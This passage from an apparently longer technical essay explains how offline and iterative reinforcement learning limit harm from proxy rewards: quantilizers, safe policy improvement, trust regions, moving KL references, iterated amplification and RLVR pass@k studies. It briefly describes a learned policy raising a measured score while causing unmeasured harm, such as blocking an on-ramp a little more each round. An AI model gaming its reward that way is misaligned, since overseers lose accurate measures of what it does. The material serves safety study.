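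Designers can evaluate actions missing from the data if they trust a model of how actions resemble one another. Jin and colleagues apply their method to tasks in which rewards and transitions depend linearly on known features. The penalty then depends on how well the data cover those features instead of the exact action. If a drug's effect changes linearly with the dose, records for 5 mg and 10 mg provide good evidence about 7.5 mg, even if no patient has taken that dose. If the effect isn't linear, the estimate for 7.5 mg could be badly wrong without a large penalty.

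### Ten choices made at random

An offline learner can also produce a whole sequence of actions that nobody has taken. Suppose a task has ten steps, each with two possible actions. One action earns a point, the other earns nothing, and neither affects later steps. A reference policy that chooses at random averages five points and gets all ten in only one attempt in 1,024.

At each step, however, the reference takes the better action half the time, so C is only 2. In 200 recorded attempts, each better action appears about 100 times. The chance that at least one attempt includes all ten is only 18%, but the learner can identify the better action at each step from different attempts and combine these actions into a policy that always scores ten.

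A learner can combine steps from different attempts only if the attempts have states in common. Suppose one driver takes a fast route from home to a bridge and then a slow route to the airport, while another takes a slow route to the bridge and a fast one from there. Since both drivers cross the bridge, a learner can join the two fast routes.

This advantage disappears if the attempts don't share states. Suppose one wrong action ends an attempt at the ten-step task. The reference still completes the task once in 1,024 attempts, but now it also reaches the last step and acts correctly there only that often. The ratio for that step is therefore 1,024 instead of 2, and 200 attempts will probably include no success at the last step.

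### Harms that depend on the whole sequence

In the original version of the task, the learned policy makes the perfect sequence 1,024 times as likely as the reference does. Because ratios multiply across steps, a ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps allows a ratio of nearly 14,000 for the whole sequence. Ratios also multiply across rounds of training if each round starts from the last one's policy.

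This adds little harm if each harm comes from a single step. Every action is at most twice as likely as before, so the total harm at most doubles. But suppose the ten steps are days, and under the reference policy a doctor chooses at random between two drugs each day. Drug A relieves the symptoms better, but ten days of it in a row damage the liver. The learned policy always chooses drug A, so liver damage rises from one patient in 1,024 to every patient.

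The usual guarantees don't cover this case. They assume that the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action, whereas the liver damage depends on the previous nine days. The designers can make this assumption hold by including the number of days on drug A in the state. Then the reference reaches the tenth day of drug A only once in 1,024 attempts, so the ratio for that state is 1,024. The learner now has a reason to avoid the full course, but it has lost the low ratio that made combining steps easy.

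*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) studies goals that depend on a whole sequence and can't be written as a sum over its steps. According to the paper, learning from recorded outcomes may then take an unrealistic amount of data.

A version of the quantilizer for many-step tasks handles the two kinds of harm differently. Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, considers an unknown harm that is a sum of penalties for the states a policy visits, with later states counting for less. An imaginary adversary chooses the penalties, but their average under the reference can be at most 1. The quantilal policy is the one with the highest guaranteed value of

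average reward − η × largest ratio,

where the ratio compares how often the new policy and the reference visit a state, and η is the weight on the harm. The largest ratio appears because the adversary does the most damage by putting the whole penalty on the state whose frequency has risen most.

If each state in the task with ten random choices records only the step and the latest action, a policy that always takes the better action visits each of its ten states twice as often as the reference does. A limit of 2 on the ratio therefore allows a perfect score while at most doubling any harm that is a sum over these states.

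If each state records the whole history instead, the same limit applies to complete sequences. The best policy then samples from the better half of all sequences and averages only 6.2 points. But it can at most double any harm that depends on the entire sequence.

A step-by-step penalty therefore avoids the cap on whole sequences only if the total harm is the sum of the harms in each state, and each state includes everything the harm depends on. So designers must know enough about possible harms to describe the states correctly, even if they don't know which states are harmful.

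*Computing an exact quantilal policy* also shows that a linear program can find the best policy in a reasonable time, even though the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. The program excludes any state that the reference policy never visits. It needs the exact probabilities of moving between states, which an offline learner would have to estimate from its data.

### Improving on the policy that produced the data

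A pessimistic learner can always compete with the reference policy, because the reference covers its own actions. But the guarantee allows for statistical error, so the new policy could still be somewhat worse. A hospital or business that already has a working policy may want a stronger guarantee.

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, assume that the designers have a model of the task and know how large its error could be for each state and action. Their method picks the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over the current policy, across all versions of the task consistent with these limits. Keeping the current policy gives an improvement of zero in every version, so the chosen policy's worst-case improvement is never below zero.

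It is important to compare the two policies in the same version of the task. A stricter test accepts a new policy only if its lowest possible score is at least the current policy's highest possible score. When the uncertainty is large, even the current policy fails this test. Petrik and colleagues give an example with two possible versions of a task:

| Policy | Score in version 1 | Score in version 2 |
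|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 2 | 1 |
| Always take action A | 3 | 1 |
| Always take action B | 2 | 2 |
| Choose A or B with equal probability | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The random policy improves on the current policy by half a point in both versions, while neither fixed action improves on the current policy in both. The random policy would fail the stricter test, because its lowest score of 1.5 is below the current policy's highest score of 2.

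The method can also improve the policy in states where the model is accurate and keep the current policy elsewhere. Its shortfall from the best possible policy depends on the model's errors along the paths that the best and current policies take, so here too it matters how well the data cover those paths. Finding the exact solution is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Petrik and colleagues therefore propose an approximation that treats the model as exact for the current policy's actions, which usually have the most data. In their experiments, it did significantly better than the standard approach when the model was uncertain.

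SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping) is the method mentioned earlier that copies the reference's probabilities for rarely recorded actions. It replaces the known error limits with a simple count of records. If the threshold is 50, a treatment with 49 records in a given state keeps exactly the probability that the reference gave it, even if it cured every patient. With 50 records, the new policy can choose that treatment every time. SPIBB thus combines a proximity guarantee for rare actions with a performance floor for common ones.

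Counting works only if the same states recur, and a robot that sees through a camera may never receive the same image twice. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a neural network to estimate values and adds a term to its training objective. This term lowers the estimates for actions the new policy favours and raises them for actions in the data. If the term has enough weight, and under some technical conditions, the estimated value of the policy is no higher than its true value. In the original experiments, CQL often scored two to five times as high as earlier methods, especially on data from a mixture of policies.

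Adversarially trained actor-critic (ATAC), introduced by Ching-An Cheng and colleagues in 2022, goes back to comparing both policies in the same version of the task. It trains one network, the critic, to find values that fit the data but make the new policy look as bad as possible relative to the policy that produced the data. It trains another, the actor, to do as well as it can against the critic. Because the actor could always copy the original policy and get a difference of zero, its policy should be at least as good as the original, apart from statistical and training errors.

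Cheng and colleagues prove that this holds across a wide range of pessimism strengths. At the right strength, ATAC also competes with the best policy the data cover. Both results require that the networks can represent the relevant values and that the actor's training succeeds. ATAC outperformed leading methods on a range of simulated robot-control tasks.

### Pessimism for language models

Training a language model on a fixed set of human preferences is an offline reinforcement learning problem with a single step. The prompt is the state, the response is the action, and the data are people's comparisons of responses from the reference model. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual KL penalty is too weak here because it doesn't reflect how unreliable the learned reward is for rare responses.

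Let e(y) be the learned reward's error on a response y, and let ε² be its average squared error on the reference's responses. A standard inequality, Cauchy–Schwarz, limits the average size of the error under a new policy:

Σ π(y)|e(y)| ≤ √(A × ε²), where A = Σ π(y) × π(y)/π0(y).

A is the average probability ratio under the new policy, and A − 1 is the chi-squared divergence. A penalty on this divergence grows with the possible error in the reward, so it acts as the uncertainty penalty in pessimism.

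Chi-squared preference optimization builds this penalty into direct preference optimization (DPO), a common direct alignment method. It replaces the logarithm of the probability ratio in DPO with the ratio plus its logarithm, which takes a one-line change to the code. If rewards range from 0 to R and the penalty has weight β, the largest ratio is on the order of 1 + R/β, compared with up to e^(R/β) under a KL penalty. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these figures are 11 and about 22,000.

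The same work gives an example with four possible responses. Here it is for 1,000 comparisons:

| Response | Probability under the reference | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rare and good | 0.05% | 1 | 0 |
| Rare and bad | 0.05% | 0 | 1 |
| Other | 49.9% | 0 | 0 |

There is about a 14% chance that the comparisons include neither rare response. There is then no way to tell from the data which of the two is good, and in this case the learned reward is higher for the bad one. With β = 0.05, the best policy under the KL penalty gives the bad response 96% of the time, about 1,900 times as often as the reference policy. With the chi-squared version and the same β, the best policy gives the bad response 0.5% of the time, about ten times as often as the reference, and the familiar response 99% of the time.

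A stronger KL penalty would reduce the damage. With the best β, the familiar response reaches 94% under KL, so the choice of penalty matters less in this small example than it appears to at β = 0.05. Huang, Zhan and colleagues also construct a more complicated example in which DPO does badly for every β. No penalty can lead the learner to the good response, because the data contain no information about it.

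In general, the new method provably competes with any policy that the reference covers. If the developers choose β to suit the policy they want to match, the shortfall is proportional to √(A/n), where n is the number of comparisons and A is now the average ratio for that policy. If they don't know which policy to aim for, they can use a β that works for all of them, but the shortfall then grows in proportion to A instead of √A.

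The bound also includes a factor of e^(2R), which is about 22,000 for R = 5. The researchers say this factor comes from the standard model of how rewards determine preferences and appears in all earlier work. The bound is therefore better evidence of how the shortfall depends on coverage than of how many comparisons developers would need in practice.

The result also requires people's preferences to follow from a single reward. People might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no single reward can produce. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that if preferences can take any form, no method can guarantee good results when the data are only known to cover one good policy.

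Developers can use the same penalty without retraining the model. In 2025, Huang, Block and colleagues introduced an alternative to best-of-N that draws responses from the reference policy and accepts each with a probability that rises linearly with its proxy reward above a threshold. Its shortfall matches the lower bound described earlier, up to a constant factor.

As with a quantilizer, the limit on the ratio keeps rare correct answers rare even if the proxy always scores them correctly. The developers can raise the limit if they have evidence that the proxy is accurate on these answers, but the reference's typical responses can't provide that evidence.

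## Trust regions and references that move

An offline learner has only one fixed dataset. If designers can run each new policy and collect fresh data, they can improve the policy in many small steps, using the latest version as the reference for the next step. These methods keep each step inside a trust region, the set of policies close enough to the current one that its data can be used to evaluate them reliably.

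### Conservative policy iteration

Ordinary policy iteration estimates how good each action is under the current policy, then switches to the action with the highest estimate in every state. With exact estimates, the switch never lowers the score. If the estimates are wrong by up to e, the score can fall by as much as 2γe/(1 − γ). The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts with each step of delay. At γ = 0.99, roughly the next 100 steps matter, and the score can fall by as much as 198e.

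Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proposed going only part of the way. Their method, conservative policy iteration, mixes the old policy with a policy π′ that usually picks better-looking actions:

π_new = (1 − α) × π_old + α × π′.

The choice of α depends on the advantages of the actions π′ would take. An action's advantage in a state is how much better it is, on average, to take that action and then follow the old policy than to follow the old policy from the start. Let A be the average advantage of π′'s actions over the states the old policy visits. If scores run from 0 to R, a step of α = (1 − γ)A/(4R) raises the score by at least A²/(8R).

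Suppose R = 1, A = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. Then α is 0.00025, so the new policy follows π′ in one decision out of 4,000, and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125.

A mixture of the old policy and a new one can include actions the old policy never takes, which makes the probability ratio infinite even though behaviour hardly changes. Small steps of this kind therefore protect the measured score, but they don't protect against a rare, disastrous action whose harm the score doesn't measure.

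### Why a small enough step cannot lower the return

The expected return of a policy, J(π), is its average total reward, with later rewards discounted by γ. Kakade and Langford proved an identity that compares the returns of any two policies:

J(π) = J(π_old) + E[Σ γ^t × A_old(s_t, a_t)].

Here s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t, A_old is the advantage under the old policy, and the average E is over paths generated by the new policy. An action's advantage is, on average, its reward plus γ times the old policy's value in the next state, minus the old policy's value in the current state. When we add up the discounted advantages along a path, every state's value cancels except the first state's, which leaves, on average, the new policy's return minus the old policy's.

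The identity is hard to use directly, because it needs the states that the new policy will visit and the data come from the old one. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, replace the new policy's states with the old policy's and call the resulting estimate L(π). To see how wrong L can be, imagine running both policies side by side and having them make the same choice as often as possible. Their first disagreement happens in a state that the old policy reached, so L counts it correctly. Errors come only from later disagreements. If the policies disagree with probability α at each step, the error is therefore proportional to α², and for small steps it is much smaller than the gain. This leads to the bound

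J(π) ≥ L(π) − [4εγ/(1 − γ)²] × KL_max,

where ε is the size of the largest advantage, positive or negative, and KL_max is the largest KL divergence in any state. The divergence is in the reversed order, KL(π_old‖π).

The update picks the policy that maximizes the right-hand side. The old policy is one of the candidates, and its right-hand side equals J(π_old), because its KL from itself is zero and its own advantages average zero. The maximum is therefore at least J(π_old), and the new policy's true return is at least that maximum. So if designers know the advantages exactly, the return can't fall.

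### How small the guaranteed step is

At γ = 0.99, the penalty is 39,600 × ε × KL_max. If the KL is k in every state, an update moves at most √(k/2) of the probability in each state. Each unit of probability moved gains at most 2ε, and the effective horizon is about 100 steps, so L can rise by at most about 141 × ε × √k. The penalty exceeds this once k reaches 0.000013 nats, enough to raise an action's probability from 50% to about 50.25%. At the best update size, the guaranteed gain is at most about ε/8. If ε is 1 and returns can be as high as 100, guaranteeing a gain of 10 points takes at least about 80 updates.

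Schulman and colleagues concluded that the theoretical penalty was too large to use. Their algorithm, TRPO, drops the penalty and limits the average KL across states, not the maximum, to 0.01 nats. That limit is nearly 800 times the largest useful KL under the theorem, and it lets an action's probability go from 50% to 57% in one step. TRPO also uses estimated advantages. In simulations, it learned to make a swimmer, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker move forward, while a similar method with a fixed penalty failed on the hopper and the walker. The researchers say only that TRPO "tends to give monotonic improvement".

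Later work narrowed the gap between theory and practice. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) proved a bound that penalizes the average divergence, as TRPO does. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) showed that a practical step with a KL limit of δ loses at most √(2δ) × εγ/(1 − γ)², where ε is now the new policy's largest average advantage in any state. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that is about 1,400ε. If rewards are between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100, so the bound gives no protection once ε exceeds about 0.07.

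PPO, the successor that many language-model developers adopted, controls the step size without calculating a KL limit. Once an action that looks better than average has become, typically, 1.2 times as likely as under the previous policy, raising its probability further no longer improves the training objective. The probability can still rise past that point, because updates meant for other actions can also change it. The theory is still in use; for example, *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) starts from TRPO's bound.

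### Why the total improvement has no cap

Each step is limited only relative to the policy just before it. Suppose a language model gives the best response to a prompt once in a million attempts. That response earns a reward of 1 and all the others earn 0. With a KL penalty of weight β = 1, one round of training multiplies the odds of the best response by e, or about 2.7. If the reference stays the same, the odds stay there. If the new policy becomes the reference, the next round multiplies the odds by e again.

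| Rounds | Probability of the best response |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 0.00027% |
| 10 | 2.2% |
| 14 | 55% |
| 20 | 99.8% |

Each round makes any response at most e times as likely as it was in the round before, but by the end the best response is almost a million times as likely as it was at the start. Ackermann and colleagues give the general rule that i rounds with penalty β lead to the same best policy as one round with penalty β/i.

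The KL divergence from the first policy also grows faster than the sum of the individual steps, since KL doesn't obey the triangle inequality. With normally distributed rewards, ten rounds of 0.5 nats each add up to 5 nats, but they raise the mean reward by ten standard deviations and leave the policy 50 nats from the first one.

Rarity delays this process only a little if every round is exact. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* shows that after t exact rounds, the policy falls short of the highest possible reward by at most β × ln(1/p)/t, where p is the base model's chance of giving a best response. If p is one in a million, β = 1 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the shortfall is guaranteed to be below 0.1 after 139 rounds. Making a best response a thousand times rarer raises that to 208. But an exact round requires knowing the reward of every response. A real learner has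 to sample a best response first, and for the sampling methods the paper analyses, the number of samples required by the guarantee grows in proportion to 1/p.

Training can also make a model lose good responses it started with. The same work constructs a problem in which the base model gives the best response at least one time in six, then trains the model with REINFORCE, a basic method that makes rewarded responses more likely. The average reward rises steadily while the best response becomes exponentially rare, and recovering it takes exponentially many steps. A KL penalty toward the base model doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to allow a good final policy is too weak to stop the early loss. A strong penalty toward a moving reference does prevent it. Kakade and Langford had found a similar failure in a task with two states, where ordinary gradient training cut the share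 of time spent in one state from 20% to one part in ten million, even though the policy needed to learn in that state to improve.

### What happens to the protection against harm

If each of ten rounds allows a ratio of 2, the total ratio can reach 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The earlier policy that had run 10,000 times without an accident has an accident rate below about 3 in 10,000. After one round, the rate is still below 6 in 10,000. After ten, it is only guaranteed to be below 31%, and after twelve the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The cap on benefits rises by the same factor, so designers who lift it by moving the reference weaken the protection just as much.

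This is the worst case, in which every round favours the same harmful actions. If each round's mistakes were unrelated to the last one's, they would partly cancel. But designers usually keep the same proxy reward throughout, so an action whose proxy reward is too high gets a boost in every round, as the best response did in the table.

A performance floor weakens much less over repeated updates. If each policy's measured return is at least as high as its predecessor's, the tenth policy's is at least as high as the first's. In practice each step may lose a little, but these losses add up, whereas ratios multiply from round to round.

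The floor applies only to what designers measure. In the traffic simulation described earlier, a policy could learn to block the on-ramp a little more each round, while average speed rose every time and no single step looked like a large change.

Designers could keep a second limit on distance from the first policy. This would restore the protection against unmeasured harm, but also the original cap on benefits. It can also interfere with the floor. *Learning to Constrain Policy Optimization with Virtual Trust Region* (2022) warns that limiting the distance to a policy other than the one that collected the data breaks the guarantee of steady improvement, although the paper's own combination of two trust regions preserves that guarantee.

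### Resetting the reference for a language model

The KL penalty in RLHF usually has a fixed reference. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) instead update the reference during training, for DPO and two related methods. A hard update replaces the reference with the current policy after every fixed number of training steps. A soft update blends a fraction of the current policy's parameters into the reference at every step. They call the DPO version TR-DPO.

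AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers with those of a standard model. After adjusting for length, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with DPO won 18.2% of these comparisons. With TR-DPO, it won 27.7% using hard updates and 27.3% using soft ones. The gain was smaller, from 40.3% to about 43%, when training started from a version of Llama 3 that already followed instructions well. Results for smaller models were mixed. On dialogue, a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with soft updates won 35% of comparisons against ordinary DPO and lost 41%.

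The models with moving references generally ended up further from the original model, and GPT-4 rated them higher than ordinary DPO models at the same large KL. This is evidence that moving away from the first reference need not lower quality. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the ratings cover qualities such as helpfulness, coherence and harmlessness on only 150 prompts, which could easily miss a rare harm.

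Ackermann and colleagues tested resets in online reinforcement learning. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts and judged it with a stronger reward model. Its win rate against reference summaries was 78.1% with resets and 62.2% with a fixed reference. On a broader set of instructions, resets were slightly better than a fixed reference for one model size and worse for two. In their experiments, TR-DPO gave no consistent improvement over DPO.

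If resets only weakened the penalty, a smaller β would work as well, but no β they tried matched resets on the summaries. They attribute this to long training between resets, which they say settles on policies whose reward changes little when the parameters change slightly, where the proxy is more accurate. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* instead emphasizes that a nearby reference makes each round easier to solve. Both explanations could be true, and neither implies that the final policy is closer to the original model.

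Fixed references can also hold back reasoning models. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), training on checkable answers tends to stall after a few hundred steps because the accumulated KL comes to outweigh the reward. ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) avoids this by periodically replacing the reference with a recent snapshot of the model and restarting the optimizer. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) uses a similar method for models that interpret images, with a reset before each harder stage of training.

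NVIDIA's report on prolonged training, *Scaling Up RL* (2025), gives average improvements of 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The gains come from the whole recipe, which changed the data, clipping and sampling as well as resetting the reference. The penalty weight was only 0.0001, and by the exponential formula, a penalty that weak would let a one-in-a-million correct answer become nearly certain without any reset. The resets therefore probably helped by keeping training going rather than by raising a theoretical cap.

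### Moving the reference by giving people more help

All these methods use a proxy reward to build the next reference. Iterated amplification, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano developed, builds it from a trusted person with more time, helpers or tools. It works like this:

1. Train a model to imitate a trusted person on short tasks.
2. Give the person a harder task and many copies of the model. The person divides the task into parts, hands them to the copies and combines their answers.
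3. Train a new model to imitate the whole group.
4. Give the person copies of the new model, and repeat.

Suppose a researcher working alone for an hour would propose a certain cure once in a million attempts. With a thousand helpers to read studies and check calculations, the same researcher might find it reliably. An agent that stays close to the group's behavior can then propose the cure often, even though this makes it vastly more likely to do so than the researcher alone. Designers escape the cap because they now rely on the group being trustworthy instead of on a limit relative to the lone researcher.

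Trust carries over only if a trustworthy person with trustworthy helpers makes a trustworthy group, even when no member sees the whole task. This could fail if someone divided a harmful project into parts that each look innocent. The new model must also copy the group faithfully, including in situations that are rare in training, where learned imitations are least reliable. If designers train the model on the group's ratings instead of its answers, the ratings become a proxy reward and the old problem returns.

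The main objection is that small errors will build up. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of the proposal, argued in 2018 that training never produces an exact copy of the target behaviour, and that a large system built from slightly faulty copies may not be safe even if the original person is. For example, if each helper makes a serious mistake on 1% of the parts it handles, a task with 1,000 parts will almost certainly contain at least one serious mistake.

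Christiano proposes redundancy as part of his reply. If three copies answer each part and the person takes the majority answer, the error rate per part falls from 1% to about 0.03%, and the chance of a mistake somewhere in the task falls to 26%. With five copies, that chance is about 1%. But these figures assume independent mistakes, and copies of one model share the same training, so they will often be wrong together. He also argues that helpers don't have to be perfect if they try to keep people informed and able to correct them, since each round can then repair some of the last one's faults. This would answer the objection if training reliably produced such helpers, but whether it does is still an open question.

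Christiano and colleagues tested the method in 2018 on five small algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network. Models trained this way learned to solve them, at worst modestly more slowly than models trained on the correct answers. A simple program took the person's place, so the tests showed that models can learn from divided tasks, but they did not show that the process preserves human values.

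### Checking each policy before it becomes the reference

Kakade and Langford analysed a stopping rule for conservative policy iteration. Before each update, the algorithm estimates the average advantage of the proposed policy and stops if the estimate is below two thirds of a chosen tolerance. With high probability, every update before the algorithm stops raises the score, and it stops within 72R²/tolerance² rounds, which is 7,200 for R = 1 and a tolerance of 0.1. But the rule depends only on the measured score. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the proxy could keep rising after the true reward had peaked, and a rule like this would have continued past the peak.

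NVIDIA's team made its checks by hand. It reset the reference when validation scores fell or levelled off. In the third of eight training stages, it also noticed that responses had suddenly become longer because the model was repeating its answers and failing to stop. The team then added a penalty for responses that didn't end properly. People who check by hand can catch visible faults that the original reward left out.

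There is less published theory on re-approval, which means testing each policy afresh for harms outside the reward before it becomes the next reference, but a simple calculation shows what it could achieve. Suppose each new policy has to run 10,000 times under supervision without an accident before it can serve as a reference. Passing this test shows with 95% confidence that the policy's accident rate is below 3 in 10,000. If the next round has a ratio of 2, its rate stays below 6 in 10,000, however many rounds came before. To be 95% confident about ten tests together, designers need 99.5% confidence in each, which raises the two limits to about 5.3 and 10.6 in 10,000. Without the tests, the limit on the accident rate after ten rounds was 31%.

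The ten tests take 100,000 supervised runs, and they cover only accidents that the supervisors would recognize at the time. People may have come to trust the first reference over years of use, long enough for slow harms such as liver damage to appear. A new policy that has run for a week has no such record. The only protection against slow harms is that it stays close to its predecessor, and this protection weakens with every round.

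## What experiments show about limits inherited from a base model

Moving the reference removes the cap in theory, but a good answer still has to be found before training can make it more likely. Good answers usually come from the model's own attempts, so researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model abilities that its base model (the model before this training) lacked, or only makes it more reliable at things it could already do.

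Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a program checks each answer, for example by comparing it with the known solution to a mathematics problem or by running tests on code. The reward is typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

### Reliability and reach

The usual measure in this dispute is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a question with probability p on each independent attempt, then

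pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

At k = 1 this equals p, so it measures reliability. At large k it is close to 1 unless p is very small, so the average over many questions is roughly the share the model can solve at all, which is its reach.

Suppose a base model solves each question in a test on 1% of its attempts. After training, it always solves half of the questions and never solves the others. Its pass@1 rises from 1% to 50%, but its pass@256 falls from 92% to 50%.

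A correct answer among 256 samples is useful only if someone can pick it out, so pass@k is what best-of-k sampling would achieve with a perfect proxy.

### Base models catch up with enough attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They drew up to 1,024 answers per question. The trained models led when each model had one attempt per question, but the base models generally overtook them once the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

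Over 450 training steps, a 7-billion-parameter model's single-attempt accuracy on 821 held-out competition problems rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while its pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. Training does not always lower pass@256. On an easier set, each of six training algorithms raised it slightly above the base model's 96.2%.

A model given hundreds of attempts can get the right answer by luck, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest grade-school math problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25.

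Yue and colleagues also make a stronger claim, on weaker evidence, that the base models could already produce all of the trained models' solutions. On 30 problems from AIME, an American high-school competition, one trained model solved 19, and its base model solved those 19 and four others. But in a sample of programming problems, a trained model solved one that its base model did not. The researchers also found that a base model gave high probability to its trained version's solutions, but they checked only two problems.

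Later work found the same pattern in smaller tests. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 grade-school problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. On factual questions, *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that the trained models' lead over their base models narrowed as the number of attempts approached 256, which suggests that training mostly made known facts easier to recall.

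### Questions gained and lost

A model may learn to solve some questions while losing the ability to solve others, and an average score can hide this. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, therefore gave each base model and its trained version the same number of attempts at each question and recorded whether both, one or neither produced a correct answer.

Their main test case was ProRL, NVIDIA's model from prolonged training with reference resets. Its base model had 1.5 billion parameters and had already learned from a larger model's reasoning. The second version of ProRL gave these results, with up to 8,192 attempts per mathematics question and up to 2,048 for the others:

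| Who solved the question | Mathematics | Other subjects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 1,349 | 1,039 | 2,388 |
| Only ProRL | 9 | 39 | 48 |
| Only the base model | 62 | 113 | 175 |
| Neither model | 127 | 666 | 793 |

ProRL could still solve 93% of the questions its base model could solve, but it lost the ability to solve more than three questions for each new one it gained. Losses outnumbered gains in all eight pairs of models that Wu and colleagues compared, although some differences were small. One 14-billion-parameter model gained 16 questions and lost 23, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

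The researchers also tested ProRL on Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles that a computer can generate and check. Here they used up to 16,384 attempts per question. These are some of the results:

| Task | Most attempts | Base model, one attempt | ProRL, one attempt | Base model, most attempts | ProRL, most attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring | 2,048 | 12% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
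| Graph colouring, 20 points | 4,096 | 0% | 88% | 90% | 100% |
| Rows of digits | 2,048 | 1% | 4% | 57% | 68% |
| Boxnet | 16,384 | 2.4% | 9.7% | 34.5% | 49.2% |
| Counting legs | 1,024 | 4% | 28% | 40% | 30% |
| Family relationships | 1,024 | 14% | 84% | 100% | 88% |

In graph colouring, the model must colour the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. On the hard version, training made the model eight times as reliable but did not change the share of problems it solved at least once in 2,048 attempts. On the next three tasks, ProRL still led at the largest number of attempts, but the base model was still improving on all three. On the last two tasks, ProRL was much more reliable but solved fewer questions overall.

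Wu and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce written solutions, with DAPO, a widely used RLVR algorithm. They used each method to train the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same problems. With 256 attempts per question, the fine-tuned model solved at least as many questions as the base model on all six mathematics tests, while the DAPO model solved fewer on four. On one test, Minerva, the DAPO model scored 41% with one attempt and the fine-tuned model scored 36%. With 256 attempts, the DAPO model scored 55%, the base model 63% and the fine-tuned model 67%.

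### The case that training can extend reach

Mingjie Liu and colleagues, who developed ProRL in 2025, argued that sufficiently long training expands what a model can solve. Wu and colleagues summarize the argument as saying that base models catch up with the trained model only in specialized areas where their earlier training was already thorough. Four of ProRL's developers also co-wrote *The Invisible Leash?*.

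This view has some support, since 39 of the 48 gains were outside mathematics, but most of the losses were too. Some of ProRL's lead in its original tests may also have come from formatting. ProRL had trained on Reasoning Gym puzzles, while the base model often wrote answers in a form the checker didn't accept. Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and made the checking more flexible before comparing the two.

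Experiments in 2026 found that some stages of training increased the range of problems a model could solve given many attempts. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained a trillion-parameter model that had seen no worked reasoning examples after pretraining. The share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts (pass@1024) rose early and then levelled off, while its single-attempt accuracy kept climbing. The researchers call these phases discovery and sharpening. The early rise may partly reflect the model learning to write out its reasoning, which it rarely did at first.

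*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) also started from models that had not yet been fine-tuned on solutions to the training questions, and found that RL raised both pass@1 and pass@32. Its explanation is that earlier fine-tuning on solutions leaves little to discover through RL.

Small values of k can be misleading, however. *KARL* (2026) reports that a trained search agent did better with two attempts than its base model did with 16, and takes this as evidence of new abilities. ProRL would have passed the same test on hard graph colouring, where it solved every question within two attempts while the base model solved 58% within 16. But the base model solved all of them within 2,048 attempts.

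Choosing harder training problems helps more clearly. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that one success in eight attempts suggests a success rate of about 1/8, which makes pass@256 almost exactly 1. More training on such a question can't noticeably extend what the model can solve, but it can make the model's answers less varied. In their experiments, some questions that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, but more became unsolvable as training continued.

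Training only on questions with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on two difficult tests. The full method, which concentrates training on questions with few or no successes, raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%. That is only three more problems out of 30, and on three other tests the method roughly matched the base model's pass@256. Ordinary training lowered pass@256 on all four tests.

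Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, supplemented RLVR with a teacher's worked solutions to a small number of problems. Each of three rounds used 10 problems that the model had solved only after dozens of attempts and 10 that it had failed to solve in 256. They trained the model first on the teacher's solutions and then with ordinary RLVR. Across five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, this raised pass@256 on mathematics problems by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models. RLVR without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points.

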